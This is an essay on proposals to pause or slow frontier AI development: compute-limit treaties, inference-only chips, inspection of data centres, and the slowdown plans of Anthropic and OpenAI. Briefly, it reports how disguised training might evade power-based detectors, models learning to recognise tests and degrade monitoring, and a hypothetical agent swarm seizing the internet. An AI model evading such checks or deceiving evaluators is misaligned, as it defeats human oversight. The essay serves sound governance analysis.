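Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its governing council, because most frontier development happens in those two countries. They estimate that a halt by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries would give the world perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. Gan found a similar difficulty for a single laboratory. In Gan's main scenario, a laboratory that stopped at once and later resumed at full speed would need almost three years of safety research to keep the risk below the ceiling, but its lead would allow only one year.

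The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ban would prevent anyone from training another model like the Chinese DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. California's disclosure law starts at a threshold a hundred times higher than the ban. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

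They would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40 per cent of its top speed, an H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, sixteen would pass the lower limit in 18 days and the upper one in about five years.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) proposed a "compute pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They would build some of the limits into the hardware, for example with chips that stop after a set number of operations, need a licence to keep working, or can connect to only a few others. A global register would track chips from the factory to the buyer, and governments would restrict production and exports. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the scheme to income tax, where the law sets the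 rate, employers withhold the money, and auditors check the accounts afterwards.

They mention limits of 10^25 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations a second for a cluster, which other proposals often use. The limit on clusters could not replace the limit on training runs, because a cluster with a tenth of that speed, running at 40 per cent of its capacity, could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about a month.

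In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers published a plan for a "hardwired" pause. Three of them, Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, described it in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making chips that are useful only for inference, which means running a finished model. Governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones arrived.

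One kind of inference-only chip already exists. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, the start-up Taalas etches the weights of Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, permanently into silicon. The company claimed the chip ran the model 74 times faster than an Nvidia H200, though nobody had independently confirmed this. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 125 such chips. Today a chip that can run only one model soon becomes obsolete, but during a pause it would stay useful for years.

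| | Draft treaty | Compute pause button | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | The US, China and as many other countries as possible | Chip makers, sellers and owners of large clusters worldwide | The US and China, preferably with others, and the chip makers they govern |
| What they may not do | Train above the limit, hide large clusters, or do research towards superintelligence | Train above the limit | Train new frontier models or make chips that can |
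| Compute limit | 10^24 operations, with approval needed from 10^22 | An agreed limit, such as 10^25 operations | Whatever the permitted chips make impractical |
| How others check | Inspectors, intelligence agencies, interviews and sensors | Chip registers, usage logs, audits and limits inside the chips | A census of old chips, monitoring of their use, and control of chip factories |
| Length and ending | Possibly decades, until researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years and experts agree that their methods work | Temporary, with regular reviews of the limit | About ten years, or longer if training does not become much cheaper |

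### One cluster under inspection

A company with 4,000 H100s, worth about $125 million at the 2025 price, would pass the treaty's upper limit in about a week if it ran them at 40 per cent of top speed. Inspectors would therefore have to notice forbidden training within days.

Under the treaty, intelligence and police agencies would first look for the chips by comparing sales records with electricity use, tips from employees and the results of surprise inspections. Fithian told Nautilus that purchases on this scale leave a lot of evidence, partly because a business that hides them from the tax authorities gives up large deductions. A company found with such chips would then move them to a monitored building or let inspectors into its own.

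Next, the company declares what the chips are doing. It might report, for example, that they are answering customers' questions with an existing model. Inspectors can test this claim without reading the questions or the model's weights, because training a model and running one draw electricity in different patterns.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of GPU supply current with a sensor outside the chip. He fitted a detector to the permitted work and tried five ways of disguising training. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the recorded training windows. When he alternated hidden training with permitted work, it caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

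The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 4,000 separate sensors would raise about 11,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for many at once, since a large training run uses most of the cluster together. A more serious weakness is that the detector relies on an initial recording of permitted work as its baseline. If the company secretly trains a model while inspectors make that recording, the detector may treat later training as normal and never raise an alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to control the chips during the recording.

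A meter on the building's power supply provides a second check. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that the best disguise its researchers found left about one run in seven undetected after a day, but needed 93 per cent more compute for the same result. The company's forbidden run would take about two weeks instead of one, giving inspectors longer to catch it.

If the company wanted to train a small model with 5 × 10^23 operations, it would have to ask first. The run would take under four days, and inspectors would check that it used only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

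Under the pause button, the chips themselves might enforce the limit, though Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that some of the necessary hardware is not ready. Under the hardwired pause, inspectors would register and monitor the 4,000 chips until the company replaced them. After that, they would focus less on how the company used its chips and more on what the factories were making.

### Inspection as accountability

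Each of these checks holds a company or a government accountable to someone else. The company gives inspectors information about its chips, the inspectors question it about odd readings, and its government can punish it. Governments are accountable to each other in a similar way. If American inspectors found an undeclared cluster in China, they could demand an explanation, and the United States could impose sanctions or resume training. Accountability to a rival is unusually strong because the rival has a strong incentive to look for cheating and can retaliate without the other's permission.

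One precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles. Each sent inspectors to the other's bases and kept a team at the gates of one of the other's missile factories for thirteen years. Chips are harder to police in one respect, because inspectors can recognize a missile by sight but can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. Inspectors also have to protect commercial secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) called for trusted and confidential ways to check claims about frontier AI.

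Supporters of a halt expect that people will be unable to answer for a superintelligence. But a halt also requires accountability, and its supporters think people can still answer for warehouses full of chips. That distinction is reasonable, because chips cannot resist inspection and someone who finds a forbidden training run can stop it before the model is finished.

The speed of detection matters as much as its accuracy. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a mathematical model of two firms that can either race or stop. When neither trusts the other enough, they always race until disaster strikes. With more trust, stopping becomes possible, and when each can detect cheating quickly enough, keeping to the agreement is in both firms' interests. Fithian and Holliday similarly assume that the United States and China would each want a pause if it could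 confirm that the other was pausing too, even without trust between them.

### Hidden chips

Smuggling shows how hard it may be to find every chip. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips by mobile network, describes the arrest of a California server dealer on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors accused him of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Another $1 billion of Nvidia chips reportedly reached forbidden destinations in three months of 2025. In the cases the paper describes, investigators worked out what had happened from shipping and payment records, months or years later.

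At the 2025 price, $1 billion would buy about 32,000 H100s. If collected in one place, they could exceed the treaty's limit in less than a day. But Fithian says training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips and probably four to six months, so the smuggled chips would need well over a year to match it, even if they were as fast. The designers of the hardwired pause worry only about runs well beyond today's frontier, so it could tolerate losses that would defeat the treaty.

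Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They therefore reject the argument that existing chips hardly matter since factories will soon make far more. They also reject voluntary registration, because each country would assume the other was hiding chips. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday concede that the pause they propose might fail without a thorough census of chips.

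New chip factories would be much harder to hide than old chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and each one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship. *AI breakout time*, an essay on LessWrong, adds that a $400 million purchase is far easier to trace than a $40,000 one.

The essay takes its title from the nuclear agreement with Iran, where breakout time meant how long Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb if it abandoned the deal, and so how long other countries had to respond. Scher and colleagues admit that keeping chips makes breakout time short. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They decided against destroying them because people would also lose the use of current AI.

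Breakout time shrinks further if countries keep buying chips during the halt. A country that would need eight months to complete a forbidden run when it signs would need only one month three years later if its stock of chips doubled every year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines how the growth of compute affects a pause between the United States and China. In one version of its illustrative scenario, a three-year pause that both countries obey still leaves a 10.3 per cent chance of catastrophe. Of this, 8.9 points come from the trailing country, whose safety research is slower. This is a good reason for rivals to share safety research as well as inspectors.

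The hardwired pause deals with breakout best, because the chips that could train a new model gradually disappear. It would also prevent most of the sudden jump that critics fear when a pause ends, since factories would first have to resume making training chips.

### Better algorithms

Limits on chips become weaker as researchers learn to train models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. Suppose a dangerous model would need ten times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra, or about a million of today's chips for five months. At that rate, it would need about 4,100 chips after five years and only 17 after ten. Seventeen chips fit in three servers, and no inspector could find them all. If efficiency rose 50% a year instead of tripling, the model would need about 17,000 chips after ten years.

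Every limit on compute would therefore stop working if training runs became too small to police, and *Is a pause enforceable?* asks how small that is. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept that the length of their pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. A halt would itself slow these efficiency gains, because researchers test new methods on the same chips, but it would have to slow them a great deal for the pause to last ten years.

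Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts lower the limit regularly. When a model reached a given score with less compute, the panel would reduce the limit in proportion. With a threefold improvement in efficiency each year, a limit of 10^25 operations would have to fall to about 10^24 within two years. This keeps the rule accurate but makes enforcement harder each time, because smaller and smaller clusters become dangerous.

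Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances AI. They note that one invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, saved about as much compute as two ordinary years of progress, and that another such invention could undo an agreement without warning. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could monitor them by conducting interviews and rewarding whistleblowers. They call such bans "normally a bad idea", and this one is the most troubling part of their proposal because officials would have to decide which ideas about computing people may pursue. But their reasoning is sound, because a halt that limits only chips will not last for decades.

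Existing models can do some of this research too. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) warns that once dangerous systems exist, governments must control how people run them, and limits on training matter less. Scher and colleagues designed their treaty to take effect before AI could automate AI research, but Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 suggests that this automation is already happening. Holliday says that inference-only chips would prevent AI from improving itself by training successors. Such chips would not stop an approved model from inventing training methods that need less computing power, which someone with hidden chips could then use.

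AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests as a remedy that inspectors could examine the jobs that use the most compute and limit how long AI agents may work without supervision. Inspectors would then have to look at what a model was doing as well as how much power it used, which would intrude much more on companies' business.

### Power and lost benefits

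A government that tracks chips, licenses training and interviews researchers could abuse those powers, and Belrose had feared that a global pause would end in tyranny. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because whoever first controlled a superintelligence might gain unrivalled power. If a private company built it, they write, between one and ten people could hold that power. They suggest keeping the authorities' powers narrow and sharing them between countries.

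This argument is persuasive about the danger of a single world ruler, because American and Chinese inspectors would watch each other. It is less persuasive about the danger to citizens of either country, whose own government would gain new ways to monitor them. Smaller countries would also have little say, because the treaty's council would start with only two members. Few countries outside the council could hold it accountable, though it would have that power over all of them.

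Under the hardwired pause, chips would run only approved models. This would give power to whoever approved the models, and the companies that owned them would face no new competitors for a decade. The plan's designers say regulators would have to stop these companies from exploiting their monopoly, but they do not consider this a reason to reject it.

Under all three proposals, people could keep using existing AI. The treaty would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars, and the hardwired plan would allow internationally run sites where scientists could use training chips for declared research. The main loss would be the benefits stronger general models might have brought. To be worthwhile, a halt of several decades has to remove far more danger than a delay of a year or two.

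### Washington and Beijing

None of this can happen unless the American and Chinese governments want it. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither was worried enough. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement in June 2026. When American companies called for slower development in September, China described the idea as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Trump said the United States would not slow down.

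The Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China on certain conditions, although a country determined to win an AI race would keep its best chips from its rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites this as evidence that the government has not fully committed to racing. It could equally mean that the government values Nvidia's sales. The sales would also add to the number of chips that inspectors would have to find under a treaty.

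Export controls have not stopped China either. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* reports that within a year of tighter American controls, the Chinese company SMIC was making advanced 7-nanometre chips for Huawei phones. But Fithian thinks China is far from making all the necessary equipment itself, and says the whole country has less AI hardware than OpenAI. Other countries could therefore slow China down without its consent, but he accepts that imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one.

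China would also have reason to distrust an agreement that froze the American lead. Scher and colleagues say their treaty would give up that lead, because everyone would have to stop. But American companies would keep the best existing models and most of the chips that run them. A Chinese negotiator would probably ask for access to both.

The people who proposed the treaty and the hardwired pause answer that political will can change quickly. Holliday told Nautilus that a cyberattack that crippled vital infrastructure might make leaders consider options they now reject. He may be right, but the break-in at Hugging Face did not have that effect, and a larger disaster could just as easily persuade each government that it needed stronger AI than the other. According to Semafor, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* asks the two countries to cooperate on a temporary pause while the industry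 prepares for safer development.

The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In its own statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

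Scher and colleagues would welcome such a beginning. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and adding limits on training once governments are ready for them. Those limits would require much more openness than an incident channel, through which each government learns only what the other chooses to report. To enforce a halt, each would have to let the other's inspectors into its most valuable data centres.

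## The plans of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow development

In 2026 many people at American AI companies began to say that they wanted to slow AI development, but that competition kept each company from doing it alone. Anthropic and OpenAI then published plans for slowing the whole industry, and each took some steps without waiting for its rivals.

### The employees' statement

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually had 1,171 signatures. They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities could then improve faster than people could understand or control the results. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development.

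The employees asked for the means to slow development but did not call for a slowdown. The signatories of the March 2023 letter had done almost the reverse, demanding a pause without explaining how anyone would enforce it. The employees' approach also let people with quite different views sign, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added a comment about a "deadly race" that no company would leave on its own. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

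### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow AI development. He wrote that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

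Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of that period could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do both, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them would greatly reduce the danger. Bostrom similarly recommends waiting to pause until there is a capable system to study.

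Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators from an organisation such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of coordination would be legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
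3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying what those governments did.

Embedded evaluators make a company more accountable without slowing it down. Amodei also wants to use them to verify any limit on speed that companies later agree to.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR's staff reviewed internal data and interviewed employees before publishing an estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

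The evaluators therefore gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that the companies have not provided the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. The evaluators also lack a bank supervisor's power to order a company to stop.

### Five principles for a law

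On 30 November Amodei published a sequel with five principles for legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), they apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What companies would have to do | Does it add accountability? | Does it reduce speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it, start using it internally and release it, and disclose serious incidents | Yes, by supplying information | Only by the time the assessment takes |
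| Testing and auditing | Submit models to a government agency or an outsider that the government has licensed | Yes, because officials could block training, internal use or release | Only when officials block something |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders roughly the access that employees have | Yes, because outsiders could check whether safety practices work as described | No |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones | No, although someone has to check that they wait | Yes, after every such model |
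| Pacing the frontier | Meet standards of safety and security that rise with a model's capabilities | Yes, because officials would judge whether they had met the standards | Yes, whenever safeguards fall behind |

In June, Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block releases. His November proposal also covers training and internal use, which is where the break-in at Hugging Face began. Under its fifth principle, officials would stop a company whose safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop voluntarily in that situation, but a law would also apply to its rivals.

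Amodei also wants states to be free to go further than the federal law in most areas. He would keep civil liability alongside the new rules, but does not think liability is enough by itself.

Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts that a legislature could define them well enough to prevent a company from writing a useless one. He thinks the assessments that Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google have published were informative because the people involved took them seriously, but a law also has to work on companies that don't. Embedded evaluators would help because they could compare what a company wrote with what its staff were doing.

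### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic also announced a delay of six weeks or more to its next model. It had planned to begin pretraining in November and would now wait until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and he would extend it if he was not satisfied with the company's progress on safety and security by January.

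The company used the time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to work on its alignment. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work over several months and was moving more than a hundred others. It also began to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The Straits Times reports that staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model, and paused general release of new ones until it could better detect misuse.

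Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may well be substantial commercially, but it probably has little effect on AI capabilities, because Anthropic's smaller research projects continued. Lifland (2026) used a model built by the AI Futures Project to estimate the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. His median estimate was that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

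### How much a waiting period would slow progress

Amodei's speed limit would slow the process that worries him most, in which each new model helps to build the next. He compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. People would have time to study a new model before using it to develop its successor, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic is trying out a shorter version. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt.

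Suppose that a company takes six months to develop one generation of models, and that each later generation takes half as long because the newest model works twice as fast as the one before it. Five generations then take

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 ≈ 11.6 months.

The fifth generation takes 11 days. If this pattern continued, every later generation would arrive before the end of the twelfth month.

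If all work on the next generation stopped during each of the four gaps between five generations, a 14-day wait would add 56 days, for a total of about 13.5 months, and a 90-day wait would add 360 days, for about 23.5 months. The wait matters most towards the end, when models would otherwise replace each other within days. With a strict 90-day wait, a company could produce no more than about four generations a year, however fast its models became.

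The real delay would be smaller, because older models would keep working. The company could use the previous model to start on the next generation, and switch to the newest model when its wait ended. The older model works half as fast, so the company loses only part of the time:

| Wait between generations | Five generations if work stops | Five generations if older models continue |
|---|---|---|
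| None | 11.6 months | 11.6 months |
| 14 days | 13.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 60 days | 19.5 months | 15.0 months |
| 90 days | 23.5 months | 16.4 months |

On these assumptions, a 90-day wait delays the fifth generation by about five months instead of twelve. The exemption for safety research would shorten the delay further, because a new model could take over safety work from employees and older models, freeing them to return to making AI more capable. Some research also serves both purposes. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is good for safety but also makes the model a more useful research assistant.

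Amodei would apply the wait only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company could also avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. Someone would have to decide how large an improvement must be to trigger the wait.

Lifland assumed that the wait would apply to every improvement from January 2027, which he admits is generous. In his model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians from a very wide range of results. He still supports the 14-day wait, partly because the company can practise the method before it matters more.

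### OpenAI's limits relative to people

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's sequel. OpenAI proposed limiting how capable models become, whereas Amodei proposed limiting how soon a model can help build the next one.

Altman and Brockman want evolving limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The two men would keep such limits even for a perfectly aligned AI, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. The UN panel worried instead about agents adopting goals of their own. An AI beyond human understanding would also be hard to hold accountable, because a forum cannot discuss a system's conduct if none of its members can follow the explanation.

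They also want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds, which amounts to a conditional pause. For the first threshold, they would require monitorability, meaning that people can tell what a model is doing and why. OpenAI has relied partly on reading models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write down before they answer. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects current methods of checking models to get worse as models learn to recognise tests. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, his example of a suitable milestone is a successor to monitors that read chains of thought.

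Altman and Brockman said shared standards mattered because OpenAI kept making safety decisions without knowing what other laboratories were doing. They said OpenAI's pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost", and that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

OpenAI's proposal is less complete than Amodei's. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI had been more specific about enforcement in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested an agreed yearly limit on the growth of frontier capabilities and an international authority, like the one that inspects nuclear sites, with powers to inspect systems and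 demand audits. Altman acknowledged in a post that the new proposal was "a high-level idea" and that the details would matter a lot (quoted in NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

### Perplexity as a yardstick

To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI favours a measure called perplexity, used alongside other tests. A language model reads text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

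exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

Pachocki argued for this measure on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he published the company's own scores. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. Once log-perplexity fell below 0.8, OpenAI saw what he called transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the drop from 0.99 to 0.8 means that perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not know what they will be.

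Better training methods would gradually weaken the compute limits in the proposed treaties. A cap based on perplexity avoids this problem because it applies to the resulting model, however little compute the developer used.

Pachocki himself listed four weaknesses of perplexity, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces. Laboratories test their models on different text, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't measure any task that people care about. It doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching models to reason step by step. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is unpredictable for any model.

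Laboratories differ in how they divide text into tokens. Suppose one company's model splits a document into 1,500 tokens with an average loss of 0.8 per token, and a rival's splits it into 1,200 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. Both have a total loss of 1,200, so they predict the document equally well, but the first company appears to be ahead because its average is lower. Regulators could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters. They would also need to keep the test document secret, because a model trained on it would get a misleadingly low score.

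Improvements after pretraining are a more serious problem for a limit on perplexity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of the progress in between came from training models to reason, and a limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's score would have done little to restrain that work. The scores may exaggerate the problem, because during those years OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. Pretraining has also improved a great deal since GPT-5.3, so a limit would do more now than it would have then.

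It is hard to choose a limit without knowing the lowest possible loss. If that minimum is 0.6, a model that improves from 0.8 to 0.7 has removed half of its avoidable error. If it is 0.3, the same improvement removes only a fifth. Pachocki expects small changes in the score near the minimum to correspond to large gains in ability, so a limit would most need to be precise there.

A low score also doesn't prove that a model is accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate of two models can have the worse perplexity. For example, a model that assigns 51 per cent probability to the right answer on every yes-or-no question is always correct but has a perplexity of 1.96. A model that assigns the right answer 99 per cent on nine questions and 10 per cent on the tenth gets one in ten wrong, yet its perplexity is only 1.27.

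PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports similar doubts from researchers at Google DeepMind, and Microsoft's head of AI objected that scores from different laboratories were not directly comparable. Altman and Brockman want to limit how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence, but perplexity also cannot show this because it does not compare a model with a person.

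These problems make perplexity unsuitable as the only basis for a limit, and OpenAI does not propose using it that way. It is more useful as a warning that a new model may have abilities nobody has tested for. Publishing the scores already makes OpenAI somewhat more accountable, because outsiders can see how quickly its pretraining is improving. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked the company for sharing more than Anthropic had.

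### The American lead and the time needed

Lifland's main objection to Amodei's plan is that it would not slow development for long enough without an international agreement. Amodei believes the right choices could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, because nobody is close to knowing with confidence how to align a superintelligence. The United States is rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, so it could not slow down for years by itself without losing its lead.

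The AI Futures Project proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring companies to spend all their compute on running existing models. It also prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research to Amodei's rising safety standards, which depend on officials judging whether a model is safe enough.

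Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He would slow China by other means, including stricter chip controls, and his September plan also included talks with Beijing. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is more secure than Amodei suggests, which would leave more room to slow down. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause if every country joined it.

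Amodei's figures support part of Lifland's objection. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment research, but by Lifland's estimate a 60- to 90-day wait would yield two to five months. The rest would have to come from a longer wait or from officials blocking models under the fifth principle. The wait's main advantage over the treaties is that it is short enough for the United States to adopt alone, but the year or two Amodei says he needs would use up a US lead of 6 to 12 months unless China slowed down too.

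### Who can confirm a delay

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm its training delay. Outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see training begin in January. Anthropic also decides when its safeguards are good enough, and which research counts as safety work during the 14-day wait. Meanwhile, the company kept selling new products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November.

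Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it was postponing pretraining by more than a month, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress and cost it revenue. It listed its shares on 19 November and announced the delay to the public on 30 November. Its share price rose 15.9 per cent that day, but index funds had to buy the shares at the same time, so the rise does not show what investors thought of the delay.

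Anthropic would risk penalties by lying in a prospectus, so it probably did postpone something. Embedded evaluators could check the rest by reading the training schedule, examining which models researchers had used, and asking employees what the work was for. A date is also easier to verify than the quality of a safeguard. But evaluators would still have to judge where safety research ends and other research begins, and they can check these things only with the access that Mowshowitz says they lack. If they depend on Anthropic's permission, they can confirm a delay when the company wants to prove it, but they may be unable to discover that the company has quietly ended it.

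### Incumbents and regulators

David Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he also thought the companies had a selfish reason for caution, because they could face enormous claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Vice President JD Vance suspected a "Trojan horse", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

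The charge is more plausible for some of Amodei's principles than for others. Mandatory testing favours rich companies, but a waiting period costs little to administer and falls hardest on the company with the best model. A smaller rival could catch up during the wait, and would have to wait itself only once its models were close to the frontier. The charge would be stronger against an agreement between today's leaders to share the market, which is a good reason to have a public authority set the limits. The fear of lawsuits that Sacks describes shows that liability is making the companies more cautious, as its supporters hoped, and is not a reason to reject the plan.

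Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a different criticism, made by Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He argues that the regulator is the plan's single point of failure. He says Amodei explains at length how to align AI, but not how to align the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that this can remove disputed judgements, because the science of assessing AI risks is too immature. He would still rather have the government make these judgements than leave each company to weigh the danger to the public against its own interests. A fixed waiting period also limits the damage a bad regulator can do, because people get 60 to 90 days to study a new model even if officials are incompetent. The power to extend the wait brings back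 the danger Le Pogam describes, since an official could use it to punish a company that had offended the president. A right of appeal would be as important for extensions as it is for decisions to block a release.

### The White House's refusal

President Trump responded to the September essay by calling the companies' fears "a hoax" and saying that whoever won AI would win. He saw AI development as a contest with China that the United States was leading. He also wondered why industry leaders would ask for rules that would bankrupt them, whereas Sacks was accusing them of seeking protection through regulation. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also thought the warnings were overblown. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported a coordinated slowdown, and Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed.

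Two weeks later Trump signed the accord under which companies would hire outside auditors. His administration was therefore willing to endorse some voluntary accountability, but not a slowdown. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but if they passed a bill containing Amodei's five principles, Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

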